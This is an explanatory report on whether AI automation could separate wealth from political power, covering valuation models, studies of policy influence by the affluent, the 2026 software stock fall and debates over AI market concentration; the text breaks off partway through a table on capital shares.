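# Whether AI-driven automation could separate economic wealth from political power

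## Wealth, political power and what separating them would mean

Economic wealth and political power usually go together. Rich people and the firms they own have more influence over government than most citizens do, and people with such influence tend to grow rich or stay rich. Artificial intelligence (AI) might change this by extending automation, the use of machines for tasks that people used to do, to cognitive work such as writing, programming and analysis. If this goes far enough, some firms' owners might lose most of their wealth but still influence governments, while others might keep their wealth but lose their influence. Citizens might live well on income from an economy that no longer needs their labour, but have little say in how it is run. A lasting separation of this kind is called decoupling.

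### Wealth and power

Economic wealth is the market value of what a person or group owns. Income arrives over time, and buyers price an asset by the income they expect from it. The standard valuation formula is V = C / (r − g), where C is next year's payment, g is the annual rate at which payments grow after that, and r is the return investors demand. Suppose a software company will pay its owners $100 million next year. If investors expect the payment to stay level and want a return of 5 percent, the company is worth $2 billion. If they come to believe that rivals will reduce the payment by 15 percent a year, the value drops to $100 million / (0.05 + 0.15), or $500 million. The owners lose three quarters of that wealth before their income changes. Wealth generally changes as soon as expectations do, while income may change years later or never.

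Much of the value of such a company consists of rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a resource in use. Rent usually exists because rivals cannot enter a market or copy a product. It matters most for information-based firms, whose main product is software, data, media or expertise. These products are expensive to make but very cheap to copy, so a firm can charge well above the cost of a copy only as long as nobody else can offer the same thing.

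Ownership of a firm involves two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights are a claim to the firm's profits, and control rights are the power to decide what the firm does, for example by voting. Different people often hold the two. Someone who saves through an index fund has a claim to profits while the fund's manager casts the votes, and a founder whose shares carry extra votes can run a company while owning a small part of it. A collapse in a firm's value destroys most of the value of the cash-flow rights but does not formally change the control rights.

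Economists divide national income into a labour share, which goes to workers, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of assets. Automation's effect on these shares depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily machines can replace workers. When it is above one, cheaper machines raise the capital share, because firms increase their use of machines by a larger proportion than the price falls.

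Political power is the ability to shape decisions that bind a whole society, including decisions about who makes and enforces them. Some of it is de jure, granted by law or office, like a minister's or a judge's. The rest is de facto and comes from money, force or organisation. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) distinguishes three "faces" of power: getting one's way on a contested issue, deciding which issues come up at all, and shaping what the public wants. Researchers can count wins on contested issues, but the other two faces are much harder to measure. For example, an owner who keeps a proposal from reaching a vote leaves little to count. Power also has no market price, so every measure of it is a proxy.

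Under these definitions, powerful people are not necessarily rich. The sociologist C. Wright Mills, whose *The Power Elite* Gilens and Page review, described an American elite of politicians, generals and executives who came largely from the upper classes but did not owe their standing to wealth as such. The link between wealth and power therefore needs to be explained and measured.

### How wealth and power produce each other

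Owners turn wealth into power most visibly by spending it. Instrumental influence is influence that someone buys or exercises deliberately, through donations, lobbying, media or personal access. In the research that Gilens and Page survey, organised groups draft legislation, pay for election campaigns, socialise with officials and hire them when they leave office, and most of these groups represent businesses or professionals. The effect of this spending is less clear. Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues followed 98 policy fights in Congress and found that the side with more resources was only modestly more likely to win. Fred McChesney has suggested that politicians sometimes extract contributions by threatening to harm the donors' interests.

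Firms also have influence that they do not pay for. The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of this in 1977, calling it the privileged position of business. A government in a market economy cannot order private firms to invest, yet jobs, tax revenue and often the next election depend on their investment. Officials therefore consider how business will react to a policy even before any lobbyist contacts them. *Politics is no Match for Business* gives the example of Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a car factory. Such influence is structural, meaning that it comes from the state's dependence on a firm's investment, services or technology.

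The difference matters for decoupling because instrumental influence costs money, so it should shrink when the money does, even if only after a delay. Structural influence depends on what the state would lose if the firm stopped operating, which can be a great deal even when the firm earns little. Many railways and power companies, for example, have been poor investments even though no government could let them fail.

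Political power also produces wealth. Legislators set taxes and tariffs, regulators decide who may enter a market, and courts enforce patents and contracts. The economist George Stigler argued that regulated industries tend to capture their regulators. Jeffrey Winters argues in his theory of oligarchy that the very richest citizens of a country like the United States dominate policy mainly on the protection of their own wealth and income. In Gilens and Page's data, the proposals opposed by both affluent citizens and interest groups were the least likely to become policy, and most of them were tax increases, which fits Winters's theory.

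Wealth and political power reinforce each other. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) describes the current concentration of American wealth as both a cause and an effect of policies that favour a tiny elite, such as low effective taxes on capital and weak antitrust enforcement. He expects AI to do more damage in such a society than it would have done in 1950s America, unless the damage itself provokes a political reaction. This cycle tends to keep wealth and power together, so anyone arguing that they could separate has to identify where it would break.

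### How tight the link is now

American share ownership is extremely uneven. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, cites Federal Reserve figures for the third quarter of 2025. The wealthiest 1 percent held 50.2 percent of corporate equities and mutual fund shares, the next 9 percent held 37.2 percent, and the bottom half held 1.1 percent, which leaves 11.5 percent for everyone between the median and the top tenth. On average, a member of the top 1 percent held about 2,300 times as much as a member of the bottom half. These figures cover cash-flow rights across all industries together, so they do not separate the owners of software companies from the owners of oil companies or show who controls the firms.

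It is harder to establish whether such owners also get the policies they want. In the best-known attempt, Gilens and Page studied 1,779 cases between 1981 and 2002 in which a national survey had asked people whether they favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. For each case they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th percentile, to represent economic elites. They also coded the positions of powerful lobbying groups and combined them into an index, ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups against + 1), counting a mild position as half a group. Because of the logarithms, each additional group on a side changes the index less than the one before. The outcome was whether the government adopted the change within four years.

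Each of the three sets of preferences predicted policy on its own. When Gilens and Page put all three into one regression, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the coefficients for the affluent (0.76) and for interest groups (0.56) barely changed. The table shows the predicted chance that a policy is adopted as one group's position changes and the other two stay neutral.

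| Whose position changes | Chance of adoption with little support | Chance of adoption with strong support |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | about 30% | about 30% |
| Affluent citizens | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

Business groups had nearly twice the influence of mass-membership groups, mainly because more of them took part in each fight. Their positions were also almost uncorrelated with the preferences of affluent individuals (−0.02). Gilens and Page had not expected this, and suggest that rich individuals tend to want less government spending across the board, while industries lobby for the spending that benefits them. This means that a firm's political influence is separate from that of its owners, and one could decline without the other.

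The study has well-known weaknesses. Its proxy for the wealthy is a household at the 90th percentile of income, which earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, far less than a large shareholder. Gilens and Page defend the proxy with a 2011 survey in which the views of the top 2 percent correlated more closely with those of the top 10 percent (0.91) than with those of the average respondent (0.69), though the comparison rests on 13 questions. The full model accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. The preferences of the middle and the affluent are also highly correlated, at 0.78 after a correction for measurement error, so the estimates of each group's influence depend on fairly small differences between them.

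Most of the critics start from that last problem. Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) questions whether such data can support Gilens and Page's causal claim that average citizens get what they want only by coincidence. Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* found that, on issues where middle-income and affluent citizens differ, policy was roughly where it would be if officials had followed the middle and ignored the affluent. This is because the two groups tend to rank proposals in the same order, even when they support them to different degrees.

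In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien counted outcomes in the same 1,779 cases. Majorities of the rich and of the middle agreed in 1,594 of them, or 89.6 percent. In the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a 53 to 47 percent split that chance could easily produce. That put the rich 11 decisions ahead over 22 years, or about one every other year, though Branham and colleagues add that small yearly advantages can accumulate into large ones. The rich did better on a comparison that allows for how hard it is to pass anything in Washington. Changes that the rich wanted and the middle opposed passed 37 percent of the time, against 26 percent for changes that the middle wanted and the rich opposed. The count also treats a bare majority the same as an overwhelming one, which discards information that the regression uses.

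The dispute continued in 2026. In the blog post *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires ...”?*, the statistician Gelman (2026) reports an exchange with Enns about a new article, in which Enns argues that Gilens's original result, which came before the joint study, is an instance of Simpson's paradox. In this pattern, a relation present in a whole body of data vanishes or reverses in part of it. Gilens had restricted his analysis to issues on which income groups differed. A reader of the blog supplied a toy example in which four proposals have support from 20, 30, 70 and 80 percent of the poor and from 20, 70, 30 and 80 percent of the rich, and the government gives both groups equal weight. Across all four, the chance of adoption rises with support. But the two proposals on which the groups disagree both have average support of 50 percent and the same chance of adoption,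 so an analyst who looks only at those two wrongly concludes that the government responds to neither group. Gilens and Page's joint regression used all 1,779 cases, so this objection applies less directly to it, but Enns holds that other common methods mislead as well.

Gelman accepts the statistical point but doubts that it changes the political conclusion. Enns himself finds that proposals are more likely to become law when the affluent like them more than other groups do. Gelman thinks this is close to what most people took from the earlier research, while Enns is not convinced that it shows an advantage for the affluent. More important here, they agree that surveys of the top 10 or 20 percent cannot reveal how much influence the very rich have. Both expect that influence to rise steeply towards the top of the distribution, which is reasonable, but nobody in this debate has tested it.

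Decoupling would also be a change over time, and these studies mostly compare groups within a single period. The Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank, argued that no statistical evidence shows the rich gaining political power as their share of national earnings grew. If that were right, the link between wealth and power would already be looser than the loop suggests. But a lack of evidence does not show that the rich gained no power, and the evidence Heritage considered concerns the affluent rather than the few thousand people who own large parts of large companies.

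Owners are also politically divided. *Polarization of the Rich*, an analysis of three large American surveys, finds that voters with high incomes and voters who own stocks divide roughly evenly between Democrats and Republicans. When one group of owners loses influence, another may gain it. Overall, the evidence supports a positive link between wealth and power in the United States. The link is strong for organised business and weaker, or at least more disputed, for affluent individuals. Its strength for the owners of the largest firms, who matter most here, is mostly inferred.

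### What would count as decoupling

Decoupling is a lasting change in a group's wealth without a matching change in its political power, or the reverse. Because power has no unit, "matching" can only mean roughly that the group's wealth and power, relative to other groups, have moved in the same direction and by a comparable amount.

Rising inequality is not the same as a separation of wealth from political power. If a few owners double their wealth and their political influence grows with it, the two are still linked. They are also still linked if both become concentrated in the same few hands, which is closer to what Krugman fears from AI. That outcome might be worse for most people than a separation would be, but evidence for it counts against the idea that wealth and power are separating.

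Lag is harder to tell apart from decoupling. A lag is a gap between wealth and power that later closes. A ruined industrialist may keep a newspaper, a seat in parliament and friends in the ministries for years, which looks like decoupling from the outside. The difference is in what sustains the power. Influence that a family pays for out of its savings shrinks as the savings run out, but influence sustained by something else, such as a service the state cannot replace or a legal right to appoint directors, may not shrink at all. No fixed number of years separates a lag from decoupling, so a gap that opened in 2025 or 2026 is too recent to classify with confidence.

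Decoupling could take three forms, and they need separate arguments.

**Owners lose wealth but keep power.** The market value of their firms falls, but governments still depend on those firms, or the owners still control media, data or political organisations. AI makes this case the most novel, because the products it can imitate are those of information-based firms.

**Owners keep wealth and lose power.** Their assets still produce income, but their money no longer gets them the decisions they want, perhaps because officials no longer need their cooperation or because a rival group controls enforcement. A single defeat is not enough to show this separation. Gelman mentions the recent New York mayoral election, in which wealthy backers could not secure victory for Andrew Cuomo, but the same backers may well win the next contest.

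**Citizens gain income and lose power.** In this case, automation makes a country richer and part of the gain reaches the public, but people lose the bargaining power they had as workers. The gain in income is in doubt. Bayraktar's model, which follows households that differ in skill and wealth, includes an optimistic scenario in which automation raises total consumption by 18 percent. Consumption by low-skilled households with little wealth still falls by 17 percent, because their wages shrink and they own few assets. In the model, these households gain only if ownership is broader or the government transfers money to them, and a government that makes such transfers can also withhold them.

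The three can happen together. Power is largely relative, so if one group keeps influence that its wealth no longer supports, some other group has less influence than its wealth would suggest.

### The argument in four steps

By the start of 2026 cognitive automation was already common in American workplaces, though estimates vary by survey. Bayraktar reports a Census Bureau finding that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when larger employers are given more weight. About 41 percent of workers used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, for their jobs in November 2025. Another survey found that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that used AI in some way. Use was still spreading, so these figures are probably low for late 2026. No large-scale replacement of labour had yet been measured, and the effect on incomes was much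 less certain than the spread of use. The labour share stood at 54.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, but Bayraktar considered the available data too thin to estimate what AI had done to workers' pay. His own rough indicator of whether the gains outweighed the losses was so close to zero that modest changes in its assumptions reverse its sign.

The case for a decoupling among the owners of information-based firms looks past this stage. Its steps come from separate literatures, and no one author seems to have defended all of them together:

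1. AI makes information goods, such as software, media and expert advice, cheap to reproduce.
2. The rents of information-based firms therefore fall, and the wealth of their owners falls with them.
3. The political influence of those owners rests partly on things that do not fall with the rents.
4. That influence lasts.

If all four hold, these owners end up with less wealth and with power that did not decline to match.

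"Reproduce" in the opening premise could mean copying a program or writing an equivalent one. Copying has cost almost nothing for decades, yet software companies have been very profitable, because the law forbids exact copies and writing an equivalent from scratch was expensive. AI could make writing an equivalent cheap. A competitor or a customer could ask an AI system for a product that does the same job, without using the original code. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would spread that ability widely, though users would still need compute, the chips and data centres on which AI systems are trained and run.

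The next premise, introduced by "therefore", depends on unstated assumptions. Cheap substitutes destroy rents only where the cost of making the product kept rivals out. A company may lose very little if its customers stay because all their colleagues use the same service, or because the company holds records that nobody else has. Even when a firm does lose, its owners may not be poorer overall. The people who hold half of all American shares do not hold only software shares. If profits move from software to chips or electricity, a diversified owner's gains on one holding may offset the losses on another. That owner would still have both wealth and power, so the two would not have separated. The argument applies best to founders and others whose wealth is mainly in one information-based firm.

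Lindblom's account of business lends some support to the claim about influence, since a government's dependence on a firm does not vary directly with the firm's profits. But his mechanism ran mainly through investment and jobs, and a firm with shrinking rents has less of both to offer. Supporting the premise therefore requires cases in which the state depends on the service itself. Even then, the word "partly" is vague, because an owner who keeps a tenth of his former influence satisfies the premise as well as one who keeps nine tenths. The most important of the four claims is that the influence lasts. Without it, the other three describe only a lag between losing wealth and losing influence, which has been common in declining industries.

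## How AI could reduce the value of information-based firms

Information-based firms depend on an unusual cost structure. In *Information Rules* (1998), Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian wrote, "Information is costly to produce, but cheap to reproduce," a line Poleg quotes in *Intelligence Is Eating The World*. Economists call the cost of making the original the first-copy cost, and the cost of serving one more customer the marginal cost.

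A firm with these costs can be very profitable as the only seller but do very badly against an equal competitor. If two companies sell equivalent programs, each gains by undercutting the other as long as the price is above marginal cost, so the price may fall until neither recovers its development costs. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a factory that could supply all the ping-pong balls in the world. Nobody has much reason to build a second one, because competition would push the price down to marginal cost and neither owner would recover the cost of building a factory. In software, the cost of writing an equivalent program has often kept out a second producer, and AI could reduce that cost.

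### What cheap entry does to a firm's value

Suppose a software company has one million customers and does not grow, and its investors require a return of 10 percent a year. A rival with an equivalent product would win half the customers and earn the same margin, m, on each, where m is the annual price minus the annual cost of serving a customer. The rival would earn 500,000 × m a year. At a 10 percent return, a permanent income is worth ten times its annual amount, so the rival's business would be worth 5,000,000 × m. Entry is profitable if this exceeds the cost of entering, F, so the incumbent can charge a margin of at most F / 5,000,000 if it wants to keep rivals out.

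If entry costs $1 billion, the incumbent can keep a margin of $200 per customer, which earns it $200 million a year and makes it worth $2 billion. If AI cuts the cost of entry to $50 million, the margin drops to $10, the annual profit to $10 million and the value of the company to $100 million. The owners lose 95 percent of their wealth in the company, even though every customer stays and no rival enters, because the threat of entry is enough to force the price down.

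If a rival would win a share s of the customers, the incumbent's value is V = F / s, where F is the cost of imitating the incumbent. The number of customers and the required return cancel out, so in this model a large company is worth no more than a small one if both cost the same to imitate.

The model assumes that the rival expects margins to hold after it enters. A rival that expects a price war, as in the ping-pong case, may stay out even when entry is cheap, and the incumbent can then charge more than the formula allows. Customers can also become their own suppliers. Suppose a business pays a software vendor $2 million a year above the cost of running the service. At the same 10 percent return, and ignoring maintenance, it would break even by spending $20 million on its own version, even if nobody else bought it. If AI reduces the cost of building that version to $1 million, the vendor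 has to lower its price or lose the account.

### Barriers that AI leaves standing

The cost of developing a product is only one of the barriers that protect an incumbent. Others raise a rival's cost of entry (F) or reduce the share of customers it would win (s), and they can preserve much of the incumbent's value. If development costs only $50 million but a rival would win 5 percent of the customers, the incumbent is still worth $1 billion. If the rival would win 2.5 percent, the incumbent is worth the original $2 billion, provided that customers are willing to pay the margin.

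**Network effects** are the clearest case of protection against imitation. A product has them when each user makes it more valuable to the others, as on a social network. A perfect copy of Facebook's software would be of little use to anyone whose friends were still on Facebook. But this protection is not absolute. Goldstein and Salib point out that TikTok, X, Pinterest and YouTube all exist alongside Facebook, and that MySpace collapsed quickly once Facebook arrived.

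**Switching costs** include retraining staff, moving records and reconnecting other systems. They explain why investors may treat two sellers of business software very differently. In May 2026, The Spokesman-Review's *US software stocks rebound, seeking to loosen AI’s grip* reported that analysts at BofA Global Research considered ServiceNow "too entrenched" in large companies' daily processes to be easy to challenge. They thought Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, faced permanent damage to its business model. AI may lower switching costs too, since a system that can write a program can presumably also help move data into it.

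**Private data** protects a firm that holds records nobody else has. An AI system can write a program for assessing borrowers, but it cannot produce thirty years of real repayment histories. **Regulation** also protects a firm when its product needs a licence or official approval. In the example, an approval process that costs $200 million on top of $50 million for development would leave the incumbent worth $500 million. **Brand** matters where buyers cannot easily check quality. In *AI doesn’t end scarcity. It relocates it* (2026), Candelon, Andres and Manchon describe a financial firm that stopped selling its data once the data had become abundant, and began selling proof of its origin and assurance that a regulator would accept it. Two of the three work in private equity, and the article is a commentary with selected examples, so it is better evidence of what firms are trying than of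 how often they succeed.

Political power can also protect a firm's value through regulation. Owners who still have influence can ask for licensing rules that raise the cost of entry. If they succeed, they keep their rents, and their wealth and power do not separate.

### Whether AI has made rival products cheaper to build

The best evidence comes from software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write and edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents that work on a task alone.

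The study matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, then compared how their output changed. It used controls from the year before because developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. As a check, it ran the same comparison for coding tools that do not use AI. Developers chose when to adopt, so the method is weaker than a randomised trial, but the matched groups had similar trends before adoption.

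Using all three generations of tools increased output at every stage of production, though by very different amounts.

| Stage of production | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

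Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to human bottlenecks, because people still have to review changes, decide what to build and prepare a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model, a stage combines code X and human effort H with equal weights, so that output is (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. Starting from X = H = 1, an unlimited supply of code raises output by only 26 percent if human effort does not change.

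AI has greatly reduced the cost of writing code, which is one part of the entry cost F in the example. If writing code were half of F and became free, F would fall by half, and so would the incumbent's value. The incumbent would lose 95 percent of its value only if testing, security, sales and support also became cheaper.

The study also followed new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased on any of the four. A growing share of new apps do not reach even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor, or users need longer to find and adopt them, and the data fit both explanations. Either way, new entrants have so far won few customers, which keeps s low and protects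 incumbents.

This is useful evidence against a rapid collapse of rents, but Demirer and colleagues do not cover enterprise software or programs that companies build for internal use, the part of the market that matters most to the argument. They also measure output and use, while the entry example works entirely through price. An established vendor could give large discounts to customers who threaten to build their own software without this appearing in app store data. Earlier work is mixed. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues in which AI agents made experienced developers 19 percent slower, although coding tools have improved a great deal since.

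Other information goods show more displacement. In the literature that Demirer and colleagues review, Reimers and Waldfogel find that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined. Goldberg and Lam find that AI images expanded the supply on a stock-image marketplace and crowded out established sellers. Candelon and colleagues describe a study of more than three million postings on a freelancing platform, where demand for translation into Western European languages fell by about 30 percent within months of ChatGPT's release. Demand for the most standard kinds of writing fell by half. Such text and images have few of the barriers that protect business software, because buyers can easily switch suppliers for each new image or translation.

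### The fall in software shares in 2026

On 3 February 2026, shares in software, financial services and asset management firms fell sharply after the AI developer Anthropic released tools that let its Claude model carry out legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis work. Bloomberg Government put their combined losses that day at $285 billion. A Goldman Sachs basket of American software stocks lost 6 percent. According to Semafor's *Software stock slide worsens on AI fears* (2026), companies with large analytics businesses, such as Thomson Reuters, were among the hardest hit, so investors did not assume that private data would protect a firm.

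In *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026), Reuters reported on 4 February that the S&P 500 software and services index had fallen for six sessions in a row, losing about $830 billion in market value. Later that month, Salesforce was down 28 percent for the year and Adobe 23 percent, according to WTOP's *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork’s Debut* (2026). The index reached its low in April, more than 26 percent below its late January level. According to Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, the main fear was that companies would use AI to build applications in-house more cheaply.

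Some investors also worried about how software firms charge. Many sell subscriptions for each employee who uses a program, so a client that needs fewer employees pays less even if no rival product exists. CNA's *Software stocks bounce back* (2026) described investors moving in early June towards firms that charge for actual usage. By then an exchange-traded fund of software companies had risen nearly 42 percent from its April low and was less than 2 percent down for the year. Salesforce shares had just risen 9.7 percent in a day, partly because the company is a major investor in Anthropic, one of the AI businesses expected to hurt software firms.

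On 6 October Jose reported that the S&P index was up 5 percent for the year and at its highest level since November 2025. Analysts expected the sector's earnings to grow by 20.6 percent in 2026, up from the 13.8 percent they expected at the end of March. Cybersecurity firms had done especially well.

Software share prices mostly recovered from their fall in early 2026, but investors still paid less than before for each dollar of expected profit. In *What happened to software stocks after the AI-driven “SaaSpocalypse”?* (2026), the British investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown gave equal weight to each software company in the S&P 500. The average share fell 27 percent between the end of 2025 and 10 April, while the whole S&P 500 was never down more than 7 percent. Software shares later regained about 94 percent of the loss, but their forward price-to-earnings ratio, which measures the price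 per dollar of expected profit, did not recover.

| Type of software firm | Median ratio at start of 2026 | At the April low | After the rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 27.1 | 24.8 | 46.8 |
| Data and AI | 57.5 | 45.5 | 88.2 |
| Large technology companies | 26.3 | 18.7 | 20.0 |
| Workplace and business applications | 20.4 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| Specialists in one industry | 26.6 | 16.2 | 18.5 |
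| Design and creative tools | 24.2 | 17.3 | 15.4 |
| Consumer and internet | 37.6 | 22.6 | 16.2 |
| All software | 26.6 | 17.5 | 16.7 |

The valuation formula V = C / (r − g) gives a rough interpretation of the last row. If firms paid out all their profits, the ratio would equal 1 / (r − g), so a fall from 26.6 to 16.7 would mean that r − g rose from about 3.8 to 6.0 percent. With a required return of 10 percent, investors would have lowered their forecast of permanent growth from about 6.2 to 4.0 percent a year. They might instead have kept their forecast and demanded a higher return for the added risk. Either way, they expect good profits soon but are less sure about the distant future, when cheap imitation would reduce profits most.

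Profits had not collapsed when the shares fell, so the drop reflected investors' expectations rather than rents that firms had already lost. A drop of 26 percent is about what would follow if investors saw a 27 percent chance of the 95 percent loss in the entry example and expected no change otherwise. The rebound suggests they later thought such a loss was less likely or further off. Jose quotes Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management, who thinks the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when additional data centres may make AI coding a bigger threat.

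As of October 2026, the owners of listed software firms as a group have not suffered the lasting loss of wealth that the argument requires. Owners of design and consumer firms are a more plausible early case of such a loss, but their firms' low valuations could reverse within months. Chip shares gained far more than software shares, which is relevant to where wealth moves but not to whether software firms lose it.

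### Whether AI developers face the same problem

Companies that sell AI models have a similar cost structure to the software firms they threaten. Training a model is the first-copy cost, and using it to answer questions (inference) is the marginal cost. Poleg points to one difference, which is that a model that reasons through a problem does new computation for every query, so the marginal cost is well above zero. A rival that obtained the model for free would still have to pay for chips and electricity. Competition can push the price down to the marginal cost, and the developer's rent is whatever it can charge above that.

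Prices for a given level of AI ability have fallen quickly. Goldstein and Salib note that in 2025 OpenAI charged $10 for o3 to read a million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), then in August released the more capable GPT-5 at $1.25. The cost of training a model to match an older one has fallen even further. GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million, and let anyone download it. Critics object that this figure excludes the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also excludes research, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for that research again.

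One estimate is that open-weight models lag the best proprietary ones by about six months. A developer can therefore charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can yet do. Suppose it spends $1 billion on a model, and free substitutes eliminate its margin after six months. To break even, it has to earn $1 billion above running costs in those six months, and then it has to pay for another model to regain its lead.

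Revenue nevertheless grew very fast. Goldstein and Salib cite an expected $13 billion for OpenAI in 2025, and a March 2026 report in The Information that its annualised revenue had passed $25 billion. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Revenue can rise while prices fall if usage grows enough. For example, it doubles after an eightfold price cut if customers use sixteen times as much. Many customers also keep moving to the newest model instead of using an older, cheaper one.

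The owners' wealth, however, depends on profit rather than revenue. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading developers operate at a large loss, and attribute the loss mostly to spending on research and growth rather than to failed products. That is plausible for a young industry, but if every lead lasts only six months, developers will have to keep doing much of this research to stay in business, even after growth slows.

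### Whether AI tends towards monopoly

Whether this erosion continues depends on the structure of the market. A natural monopoly exists where one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than two could. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that parts of the AI supply chain are already monopolies or oligopolies and that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly. Training a model is expensive but answering queries is cheap, so the average cost per query falls as a firm answers more of them. A firm with a popular model also collects more data from users, which could improve the model and attract more users. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, add that limited supplies of talent, data and computing power also favour the largest firms. They warn that AI developers could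 extend their market power into the industries that use their models. In that case, the rents of ordinary software firms would pass to AI developers instead of disappearing.

Goldstein and Salib dispute most of this. They argue that fixed costs matter only in relation to the size of the market. Training GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion and serving users perhaps $5 billion a year, while OpenAI's expected revenue was $13 billion. The training cost alone would therefore not keep out a serious competitor. Google invented the architecture behind modern language models in 2017 and had more money and computers than anyone else, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it.

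Their main argument is that leading companies may struggle to keep their advantage over followers. The cost of training a model to a fixed standard has been halving roughly every eight months, which reduces it to one eighth in two years. They compare this to a railway age in which the price of laying track fell at the same rate, where the first railway could not have kept its advantage for long. Performance also rises slowly with the amount of computation used in training. If, for illustration, it rises with the tenth root, doubling performance takes 1,024 times as much computation, while a rival with a tenth of the leader's computation falls only about 21 percent short. The leader's protection depends on what customers will pay for that last 21 percent.

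Goldstein and Salib also think that user data has become less important. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This method depends on good problems, which are scarcer than records of conversations. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could matter again if models have to learn physical trades by watching people work.

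*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how the AI market could stay concentrated. If advanced AI keeps requiring large investments and proprietary knowledge, a few companies could supply the whole world, since they can deliver software over the internet to almost anywhere. Governments that want growth and fear foreign competitors would give these companies favourable rules, which would help them buy other businesses. Because AI has military uses, the state would eventually protect them as partners. The companies could then use their market position to exert political power, including by denying others access to AI.

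Carvalho presents this as an extreme possibility, not a forecast. He also says that the concentration depends on the leaders' "moat", meaning how hard and expensive it is for others to catch up, so he disagrees with Goldstein and Salib less than it first appears. Up to early 2026, catching up has been fairly cheap, which favours Goldstein and Salib. However, their evidence does not address his point about the state. If governments restricted who may train or release advanced models, new entrants would also need permission, which cheaper computing would not make easier to get.

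Firms can also keep some rent without a monopoly. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a standard model of equal competitors in which market power is 1/m for m firms. Going from one firm to four reduces market power from 1 to 0.25, while going from ten to twenty-five reduces it only from 0.10 to 0.04. Because the first few rivals cause most of the reduction, competition among three or four leading developers may eliminate much of a monopolist's profit, but not all of it. The paper describes the markets for chips, cloud services and access to leading models as closer to a concentrated oligopoly than to perfect competition.

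In Carvalho's scenario, the owners of AI companies gain wealth and power together, whereas in Goldstein and Salib's, the two might separate. Goldstein and Salib imagine world output reaching $672 trillion by 2045, with four AI companies that have together automated about 6 percent of the economy and each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their margins to 1 percent, similar to a grocery chain's, so each makes $100 billion in profit, a smaller share of world output than Google's profit is today. Goldstein and Salib still describe these companies as immensely powerful. But the scenario gives figures only for revenue and profit. It illustrates how a company could be indispensable without making its owners correspondingly rich, and leaves open whether those owners could use that position politically.

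## Whether wealth would move to capital, compute, energy and land

AI may reduce the value of software and media companies and still make rich people richer, because most large fortunes also include other assets. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel give the strongest version of this objection in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They argue that once machines can replace human labour, nearly all income will go to owners of capital. Without heavy redistribution, the people who start out richest and save most would eventually own almost everything.

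### From full automation to a higher capital share

Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to grow over the generations because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when machines needed workers. A delivery company with ten drivers, for example, gains a lot from its tenth van but very little from an eleventh. As owners accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less, while workers had more equipment to use and earned more. The share of income going to capital in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent.

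Economists often describe this relationship with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = A(αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is productivity and α is the weight of capital in production. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). In a competitive market each input earns what its last unit adds to output, which gives

capital income / labour income = [α/(1 − α)] × (K/L)^(1 − 1/σ)

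Suppose that capital receives 40 percent of income and labour 60 percent, and that capital per worker then grows a hundredfold. The new split depends entirely on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

| Elasticity (σ) | Ratio of capital to labour income is multiplied by | New capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.7% |
| 0.72 | 0.17 | 10% |
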